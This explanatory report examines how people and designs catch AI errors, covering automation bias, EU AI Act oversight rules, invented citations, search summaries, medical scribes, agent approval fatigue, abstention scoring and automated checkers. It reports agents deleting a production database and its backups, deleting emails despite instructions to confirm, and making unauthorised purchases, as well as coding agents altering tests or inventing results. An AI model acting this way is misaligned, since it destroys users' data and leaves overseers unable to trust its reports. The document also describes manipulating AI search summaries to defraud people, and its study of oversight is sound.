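Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all already trained in using AI, six written cases to diagnose with recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the model's ordinary recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The doctors could ignore the AI and consult other resources.

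Doctors who saw the ordinary recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who saw the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Half of the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

The doctors evidently did not catch all the errors, despite their medical education and AI training. But both groups had AI advice, so the experiment can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better without AI. It was also small, used written cases instead of patients, and included errors in half of the recommendations given to the misled group. Newer models make fewer errors than GPT-4o, so doctors would have fewer chances to be misled, but they would not necessarily be better at noticing the remaining errors.

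### What the EU AI Act requires

Some laws require human checking of whole classes of AI systems. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan.

Article 14 puts most of the burden on providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and build in oversight measures where this is technically feasible. They must also identify any measures that the deployer should put in place. As far as is appropriate to the risk, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

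- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The rule is usually stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

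Deployers have their own duties under Article 26 of the EU AI Act. A bank that uses AI to assess loans, for example, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Having any available employee routinely approve the AI's assessments doesn't meet this requirement.

However, Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't necessarily prevent it, as the trained doctors in Pakistan showed. The Act also does little about a lawyer who uses a general chatbot to write a brief, because this is not one of its high-risk uses.

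The EU has postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. It will therefore be some time before anyone can measure whether the requirements reduce harm.

### Whether human oversight makes flawed systems acceptable

Ben Green, a researcher who studies government use of algorithms, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a system it otherwise could not defend. If an algorithm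 is too unreliable to decide alone who gets welfare benefits, adding an official who rarely catches its mistakes makes it look safer without fixing it.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could review both the justification and the evidence before the agency adopted the algorithm.

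In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system, such as its overseer, can absorb the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected when the plane's speed sensors iced over, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They received much of the blame for the crash.

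The idea fits some AI overseers better than others. It is hard to see the Alabama lawyer as a scapegoat, since he chose the tool and could have looked up every case. A much clearer example would be a nurse whose hospital makes her sign off on hundreds of AI-drafted notes per shift, because the hospital decides how long she has to read each one.

A common reply to Green and Elish is that oversight fails when organizations do it badly, and that it can work if the overseer has enough time, authority and information. Sterz and colleagues (2024) develop a version of this view in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arguing that an effective overseer needs the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions.

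The Alabama case partly supports this reply. The uncle's lawyers had access to real case law, a chance to tell the court what they found, and a strong motive to find mistakes, and they found a great many. But they estimated that responding to the fabricated authorities cost $17,200. Oversight of this quality would cancel out much of the time AI saves.

Authority and good intentions alone do not make a person's checking effective. Scientific American describes a simulation of drone warfare in which participants classified people in images as civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then commented on their choices at random. Participants' first judgments were mostly right, but they usually changed their minds when the robot disagreed. They had the final say and, according to the researchers, took the task seriously, but they had no way to tell that the robot's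 comments were worthless.

Green's position and the reply to it both imply that a deployer should have to show that its overseers catch errors. A hospital could plant errors in a sample of AI-drafted notes, correct them before anyone acted on them, and count how many the staff noticed. If the staff missed most of them, the hospital would need to give them more time or better information, or stop using the system for that task.

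### Do uncaught errors spread?

An error that gets past its first reader may do more harm later. In the 2026 law article *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, Eldar Haber argues that AI errors spread through professional records. A lawyer, doctor or researcher uses a consumer AI tool and includes a polished error in a document. Colleagues trust the document and repeat the error in their own work. With each repetition, the error looks more legitimate and becomes harder to trace, until nobody can distinguish it from real knowledge.

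Haber thinks current law deals poorly with this because it concentrates on institutions and single incidents. He proposes intervening at five stages: prevention, containment, control, mitigation and resilience. If he is right, the loss L from one missed error could be far larger than its first reader would expect, because it would include the harm from every later copy.

Haber words much of the argument as a possibility ("could", "may"), and the evidence differs from step to step. False citations certainly do enter professional documents. He mentions a 2025 White House report on children's health that contained fabricated sources, probably from AI. Reporters noticed them, and the government issued a revised version.

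The best-documented fake legal case has barely spread. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had cited fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case of this kind, and attached one of the fakes, *Varghese*, to his opinion as a warning. The two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, initially imported the full text of *Varghese*, with links to other fake cases that it cited. According to UNC Law Library, both removed the text within days and now put warnings on decisions that discuss suspected fakes. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, to describe the danger of hallucinated cases.

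This is reassuring about fakes that someone exposes, but it is weaker evidence about fakes that nobody exposes, because *Varghese* was the most famous fake case in the country and was watermarked with a warning not to cite it.

Haber's argument has more support in science. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The share they could not match to a real publication was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. They attribute the excess to AI and estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. In the collection of journal articles, invented references made up about 0.27% of the total by August 2025.

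Later checks removed few of the invented references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, got past its moderators. The researchers also followed 2,241 biology papers from first online draft to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

The evidence that other scientists then copy these references is weaker. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, that match no real publication but appear in other papers' reference lists. Some authors may have copied them from earlier papers, but others may have independently received the same invented title from a similar AI model. The main estimate could also miss some of the most cited fake references, because the researchers counted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed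 consistent evidence that several papers had cited it.

A claim can also be true even if the reference cited for it is invented, and the study does not trace any invented reference to a wrong scientific conclusion or a harmful medical decision. There is therefore good evidence for Haber's account of errors entering the record and staying there, but much less for the repeated copying that would make them so dangerous. His claim that hallucinations become more common as models improve also looks out of date, given the falling error rates of newer models and the decline in Charlotin's counts.

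Researchers can count invented references, but Zhao and colleagues consider it more common, and harder to detect, for an author to cite a real source that does not support the claim. Their method checks only whether a title exists, so it would count those citations as correct.

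## Checking when AI is built into other tools

Someone who opens a chatbot has chosen to use AI and knows which words came from it. Many people now get AI output without choosing to, because companies have built AI into search engines, office software, medical records and programming tools. This can make it harder for them to doubt an output, check it, find a mistake or act in time.

### What embedding removes

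When AI is built into other tools, people first lose the choice of whether to use it. Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the other search results whether or not anyone asked for one. Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into Windows 11 and its office programs, although TechSpot points out that the terms of use include the warning "Use Copilot at your own risk". Someone who opens a chatbot has at least had a moment to consider whether AI suits the task.

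People may also not know that a text came from AI. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) suggest that many of the more than 2 billion people who see these summaries may not realize that a machine wrote them. Google labels the summaries, but labels often don't stay with the text. A doctor who uses an AI note-taking tool knows that AI wrote the note, but a colleague who opens the record a year later may see no sign of it.

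Readers can also lose access to the source. They see a search summary instead of the web pages it is based on, or a medical note instead of the conversation it describes. Unless the tool keeps a link to the pages or a recording of the conversation, they have nothing to compare the text with.

A chatbot's user normally has to do something with an answer before it can cause harm, such as copying it into an email, and may notice a mistake while doing so. An agent connected to the email account can send the message itself, without giving the user that chance. If the agent works overnight, there may also be no user watching, in which case nobody catches a mistake until someone discovers the damage.

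### How accurate Google's AI Overviews are

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to the Times article, republished in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the summaries answered 85% of the questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% by February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

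But the links became less useful for checking. The share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Oumi reports that only 39% of the February summaries were both correct and fully supported. This standard is strict, because a summary fails if it has one unsupported detail, even if that detail is true and has little to do with the question.

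Following the links in an AI summary doesn't always show whether the summary is right. An AI Overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, when the right year was 1986. It linked to a Facebook post that gave no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Another summary said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but a reader could have caught the error by following its link to the organization's own site, which listed him.

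Google told the Times that the test had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replies that on a version of SimpleQA that Google has fact-checked, Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their original results. That is a good answer to the first complaint but not to the second, because SimpleQA's questions are meant to be challenging. The error rate on everyday searches could well be lower than 9%.

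The Times also reports that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than 5 trillion searches a year. This estimate seems to count a summary for every search. Xu and colleagues got one for only 13.7% of their searches. If that share held for all searches, the figure would fall to about 7 million an hour, even with a 9% error rate.

Xu and colleagues used 55,393 queries that were trending on Google in March and April 2026. They split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims and used an AI model to compare each with the full text of the pages cited. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, or about 1.4 claims per summary. They conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not mention another 7.0%.

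Oumi found a much higher share of unsupported claims, about a third, probably partly because it compared claims only with the passages Google had linked to, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages. Oumi's questions were also harder. Neither sample is typical of all searches, since about half of the trending queries were about sports. In both tests, a claim could be unsupported and still true.

### How seldom people follow the links

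Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a search page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% for pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after seeing a page with a summary (26% against 16%).

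The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because Pew recorded at most three of each summary's links. Searches that produce summaries are also more likely than others to be questions, which a short answer might settle. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment that avoids this problem, in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. The summaries themselves therefore seem to reduce visits to other sites.

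People can also notice an error without clicking anything if the ordinary search results contradict the AI's answer. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview said there were no credible reports of his death, but a headline just below it mentioned the "mystery" over how he died.

Still, based on the Pew figure, people can catch at most about one error in 100 by clicking through to the cited pages, even if every click reveals the mistake. This assumes they are no more likely to click when a summary is wrong.

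Some people deliberately put false information into the summaries. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and named himself the best competitor among tech journalists. Google's AI repeated it a day later. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports a far more serious case, in which the FBI alleges that a man used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional football player, and that he and a partner defrauded dozens of women of $1.3 million. Looking a person up on Google is a normal way to check their story, so a false summary can mislead people who are being careful. Google may have to pay for some false summaries, since *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports that a court has held it liable for them.

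### Notes that doctors did not write

AI scribes listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's note. In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general published findings on 20 of them. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), nine invented information and added to patients' treatment plans, for example by ordering blood tests nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

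These are counts of products, so they don't mean that 45% of real notes contain inventions. The tests used two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives a better picture because it reports a trial with real patients, in which doctors rated 356 AI-drafted notes from 2024. More than 80% had no significant errors, but a few had errors that could have seriously harmed a patient if left uncorrected.

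A doctor will catch some mistakes at a glance. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic where the AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for "plant care". After a patient talked about having had cancer, another draft included advice to continue chemotherapy. The second error is more dangerous because it looks like something a doctor might write.

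Ontario's approval process did little to reduce the number of errors doctors had to catch. Note accuracy counted for only about 4% of a product's score, according to AI Directory. The auditor recommended that the systems require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. This would restore the pause before a note enters the record, but a doctor could still click "confirm" without reading.

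### Agents that delete, send and buy

A coding assistant can do damage before anyone sees what it has written. In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, disclosed that a Cursor coding agent had deleted his company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds. According to PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes*, the agent ran into an obstacle during another task and decided to delete a storage volume. It used an access token created for a different purpose, and the deletion required no confirmation.

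Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the cases where the outcome for the user was known, 40% involved permanent losses. Of those where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%. People are probably more likely to report disasters than minor mishaps, so these percentages may be higher than they would be for agent errors in general.

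Telling an agent to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to "confirm before acting". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, it deleted hundreds of emails, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. She had tested the agent on a dummy inbox, but according to the accountancy body ICAEW, her real inbox was so large that the agent lost her original instruction. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of instructions similarly dropping out of an agent's working memory.

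Agents have also spent money without permission. In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), a Washington Post reporter describes asking OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen with his credit card for $31.43, including delivery.

Companies don't always accept that such failures are AI errors. TechSpot reports that Amazon's cloud service had at least two outages after engineers let an AI coding tool make changes without enough oversight. Amazon blamed user error. The engineers did choose to use the tool that way, but blaming them also draws attention away from the tool's design, much as we would expect from Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone.

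### How errors add up over many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and one mistake can spoil the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects a mistake. The chance that all t steps succeed is then

P(all succeed) = p^t

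With 20 steps that are each 99% reliable, this is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

| Reliability of each step | Chance that 20 steps all succeed | Number of steps at which the chance falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

Raising an agent's accuracy at each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, even though the improvement looks small for a single answer.

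Real errors are not independent. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) emphasizes that later steps in long tasks rely on earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total and found that seeing their own earlier mistakes made many models more likely to make new ones. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this problem, and one version of GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps. Further mistakes make a failed task worse, but they don't reduce the 82%, which depends only on avoiding the first mistake.

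The 82% figure can also be too pessimistic. If the errors are concentrated in a few difficult tasks, more of the other tasks finish without errors. An agent that notices and fixes its own mistakes will also do better.

If a user reviews every step and catches and corrects 20% of the errors, the chance of an error-free result rises only from 82% to 85%. Halving the error rate of each step instead would raise it to 90% without any review.

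### Why approval becomes routine

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, send a message or spend money. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. Anthropic therefore arranged an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

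Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, but low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Approval becomes routine partly because careful reading, like checking a chatbot's answers, so rarely finds a problem. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 16 seconds to consider, a user spends almost four and a half hours reading for each dangerous one. Refusing a request also delays the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

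Even a user who reads every request may not have enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable.

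Fatigue doesn't explain everything, though. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of those seven:

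| Action nobody had asked for | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% |

Another group saw only 10 requests, because a model approved the other actions automatically. If fatigue were the main problem, this group should have been more careful, but it allowed 46% of the unrequested actions. Some participants may have allowed them by choice rather than by mistake, because they liked the extra help. This explanation is more plausible for the call to the airport than for the deleted timesheet.

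### When embedding makes checking easier

Building AI into a tool can also help people check the AI's work. A chatbot in a separate window may not have access to the user's files, whereas an embedded assistant can show the contract clause a summary is based on, run a program's tests or keep the old version of a document.

Hossain and colleagues found that better information can help people reject many more unsafe actions. They gave 80 volunteers 12 approval requests each, half of them for unsafe actions. People allowed 55% of the unsafe actions when they saw an ordinary request, but only 24% when the screen showed their original instruction, the relevant history and the combined effect of the agent's steps. With the more detailed screen, they also took about twice as long (33 seconds against 16) and approved slightly fewer safe actions (86% against 92%). Someone facing hundreds of requests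 might not keep up that effort, especially if almost all were safe.

People also seem more willing to object when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of these rejections may be about taste rather than errors, but they suggest that users read the plans. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps one by one but interrupt the agent more often, so less approval doesn't necessarily mean less supervision.

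Programming is perhaps the most favorable setting for checking, because a test can expose an error that nobody noticed while reading the code. But the agent may also be able to change the test. Some of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected describe agents that altered tests so that faulty code would pass, or made up the results.

Undo is useful even when nobody spots the error in advance. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent inspect and reverse its own work. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents corrected the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. This works for files, but it can't make a leaked password secret again.

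## Design that stops errors before they reach the user

An undo button limits the damage after an error has happened. Providers and deployers can also act earlier, so that fewer errors reach anyone.

### The order safety engineers use

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard, then to contain it, and only as a last resort to warn people and train them to take care. Hospitals face this choice with concentrated potassium chloride, which can stop a patient's heart if a nurse injects it undiluted. They can take the vials off the wards and have the pharmacy send up diluted bags, lock the vials in a separate cupboard, or put a warning label on each one. Taking the vials off the wards is safest because nobody there can then pick one up by mistake, whereas a label works only if the nurse reads it, even at the end of a night shift.

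Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration*, measured one form of containment at a large American teaching hospital. Nurses on some units scanned barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband, and software alerted them to a mismatch with the doctor's order. Not counting timing errors, they made errors in 6.8% of doses, compared with 11.5% on units without scanners. Potentially harmful errors fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. The study shows that containment can reduce errors, but more than half of the errors remained, and the study didn't compare scanners with extra training.

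The EU AI Act lists measures for high-risk systems in the same order. *Article 9* requires providers to first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must then add controls for the risks they can't eliminate. Information and training for deployers come last.

The provider must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds defined in advance. But the article gives no numbers, and the remaining risk only has to be "judged to be acceptable", so a provider could set itself an easy test. These duties have the same limited scope and delayed start as the Act's rules on human oversight.

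### Declining to answer

With abstention, a system estimates how likely its best answer is to be right and says "I don't know" if the estimate is below a threshold. Errors get through if the estimate is too high, and the user loses right answers if it is too low. Even a very knowledgeable model needs this option because, as Kalai and colleagues note, some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

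Because most tests reward guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a different scoring rule in each question. The rule tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

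This is above zero only when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). If a model is 70% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. If it is 80% sure, the expected score is +0.2, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

The rule has to state the threshold t because no single value suits every question. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for usually does much less harm than a wrong weight limit for an elevator.

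In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way for a system to decline to answer, using four leading models from 2025. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and declined if they didn't.

| Model | Right answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check |
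|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

For every 100 questions, the check kept 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones from reaching GPT-5's users. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. But a ranking based only on right answers would have placed all four models lower for using the check.

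### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The same four models declined more often when the question stated a higher penalty, but they were still overconfident. Without the double-answer check, all four scored worse at penalties of 3 and 9 points than a system that declined every question.

Smaller models may ignore the threshold altogether. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At t = 0.75, they declined 20% of questions on average, and 91% when Moon added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the rate, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the number, so someone who saw only the 91% could easily mistake it for caution.

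Moon also tried making the comparison outside the model. A separate program turned the model's judgment of its own answer into a probability and released the answer only if this exceeded t. At t = 0.5 it released 46% of answers, of which 71% were right. At t = 0.9 it released 4%, of which 89% were right. However, Moon had tuned the program on the same set of questions. When Moon tuned it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another at t = 0.75, it released so many wrong answers that declining every question would have scored better. A company could have the same problem if its customers ask different questions from those in its tests.

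Training may work better than instructions. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small model to follow whatever accuracy target the user states. They trace an earlier failure to a detail of the training method, which scores several responses to the same question and then rescales the scores by how spread out they are. If the responses get only two different scores, for example because the model answers wrongly in some and declines to answer in the rest, the rescaling cancels out the size of the penalty, so a 9-point penalty for a mistake has the same effect on training as a 1-point penalty.

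He and colleagues removed the rescaling and kept the largest penalties from dominating the training. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the target but still fell well short of 90%.

Too large a penalty for wrong answers can make a model useless. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a small model with a penalty four times the level at which answering everything and declining everything would score the same. The model ended up declining even problems it had always solved before.

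Some public tests now penalize errors. For example, the net score on AA-Omniscience uses the penalty for t = 0.5. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero and that the best scored 13. The leader in December 2026 scored 67, even though Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that were too easy. Much of this gain probably comes from models knowing more rather than declining to answer more often.

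*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the company also added AA-Omniscience to its main index of model quality when it dropped three older tests. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues had asked for, since they doubted that a separate hallucination test would change much while the main rankings still rewarded guessing.

### Grounding answers in documents

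Grounding ties an answer to documents that are meant to support it. The system searches a chosen collection for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer based on them. For example, a bank's chatbot can use the current list of fees instead of whatever the model learned in training.

The passage a model needs to answer a question may never reach it. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, examined 221 selected cases from their own product and found that in 118 of them the software had lost the text containing the answer before the model could read it. After a repair, the software kept the text in all 221. This kind of fault is easy to fix once somebody finds it, but users are unlikely to notice it.

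The search can also return a passage that is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares several grounded systems, including the commercial product CustomGPT.ai. In every system, about 2% of answers were wrong even though the search had returned sources.

The same comparison included questions that the documents could not answer. Some systems declined all of these, while others answered up to 98% of them from the model's own memory. The company's documents don't support such answers, though they aren't always false. The difference came from how each system was set up to behave when its search found little, so a deployer may be able to prevent many of these errors by changing a setting. Caution has drawbacks here too, as about 11% of CustomGPT.ai's refusals came with citations, which suggests it may have had enough evidence to answer.

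*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports similarly good results for GPT-5.1. In each of six setups with 76 questions, the retrieved text supported more than 96% of the claims in an average answer, though only about 67% in the worst answer. But GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes.

These low error rates may not carry over to other subjects. The legal research tools discussed earlier also retrieved real documents, yet they hallucinated far more often. Grounding also can't correct errors in the source. Kalai and colleagues point out that grading that gives no credit for declining to answer still rewards guessing when a model's search finds nothing.

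### Automatic checks before release

An automatic checker examines a draft answer before the user sees it. It usually splits the draft into separate claims and compares each claim with the documents the draft was based on. It then releases the answer, sends it back for another attempt or blocks it. The checker may be a second language model, but ordinary code is better at catching some errors. Code can look up whether a court case exists, add up a column of figures or run a program's tests.

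*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) points out that a checker that catches 95% of unsupported answers still passes one in twenty, which can mean thousands of errors a month in a busy system. It proposes several layers of checks and multiplies their miss rates to estimate how many errors escape. This calculation is valid only if the checks fail independently.

Suppose checkers A and B each miss 20% of errors. The share that gets past both is

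P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose two checks, A and B, each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both, or 40 out of 1,000. If they have the same blind spots, B misses everything that A missed, so 200 get through and B adds nothing. If B misses half of the errors that A missed, 100 get through.

Two language models are unlikely to make fully independent errors, because whatever led one to write a falsehood may also lead the other to accept it. A language model and a database lookup probably share fewer errors. A provider can measure the overlap between two checkers by giving both the same known errors and counting how many both miss.

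A drawback of independent checkers is that they can block more right answers than identical ones. Suppose each checker wrongly blocks 5% of right answers and either one can stop an answer. Two identical checkers would still block 5% of right answers, but two independent ones would block almost 10%. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong.

| Checks | Errors that get through | Right answers blocked |
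|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| A alone | 10 | about 48 |
| A and B, independent | 2 | about 93 |

Adding B stops 8 more errors and blocks about 45 more right answers. It is worth doing only if an error is at least five or six times as bad as losing a right answer.

No checker can enforce every rule perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any text of any length, a program can block everything a rule forbids and pass everything it permits only if some algorithm can always tell the two apart. An algorithm can check any text against a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can perfectly enforce a ban on false statements, because none can decide the truth of every statement, even in arithmetic.

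The proof means that nobody can promise a perfect filter for falsehoods in general, so Amer and colleagues recommend that rules of this kind state a tolerated error rate instead. It doesn't show how often a checker will be wrong in practice, and a good one may rarely make mistakes.

### Limiting what an error can do

One way to reduce the harm from errors that get through is to give the system a narrow job. A city's parking-permit assistant that answers only questions about permits won't give anyone bad advice about chest pain, and the city can test it on most of what people are likely to ask.

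A general chatbot can have blocked topics. In 2024, Google made its Gemini chatbot decline questions about elections and send people to Google Search. Recognizing the topic is difficult. Unusual wording can get a blocked question through, and the filter may refuse a harmless question about electing a school's student council.

Permission limits control what an agent can do, and they are often easier to enforce than rules about what it can say. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a list of named actions, without determining whether any text is true, if it can check each action in advance and stop it. If the access token in the PocketOS case had not allowed deletion, then however bad the agent's reasoning was, it could not have used the token to delete the company's database.

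Someone still has to write the right rule for the monitor. The monitor would need a rule that covered the whole sequence of steps to stop the agent that asked to send raw invoices to an auditor.

Making actions reversible helps when people notice an error late. Suppose an agent deletes files that would cost $1,000 to recreate but only $10 to restore from a backup, and the owner notices in time in 90% of cases. The backup cuts the average loss from $1,000 to 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $109. The backup must be out of the agent's reach, unlike PocketOS's backups. Some actions can be reversed only briefly. An email program can hold a message for a minute before sending it, but nobody can take back a message the recipient has read.

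In a staged release, a provider gives a new version to a small share of users and expands access only if few problems appear. This catches common faults well but can miss rare ones. If reviewers find no dangerous errors in 10,000 answers, the provider can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. With a billion answers a day, there could still be up to 300,000 dangerous errors a day.

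The provider can also withdraw a feature that does harm. In January 2025, Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications. The month before, the BBC had complained about a summary that made it look as if the BBC had reported that Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect, had shot himself. Withdrawing a feature stops further errors, but it also removes the accurate summaries and doesn't help people who were already misled.

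### What these measures cost

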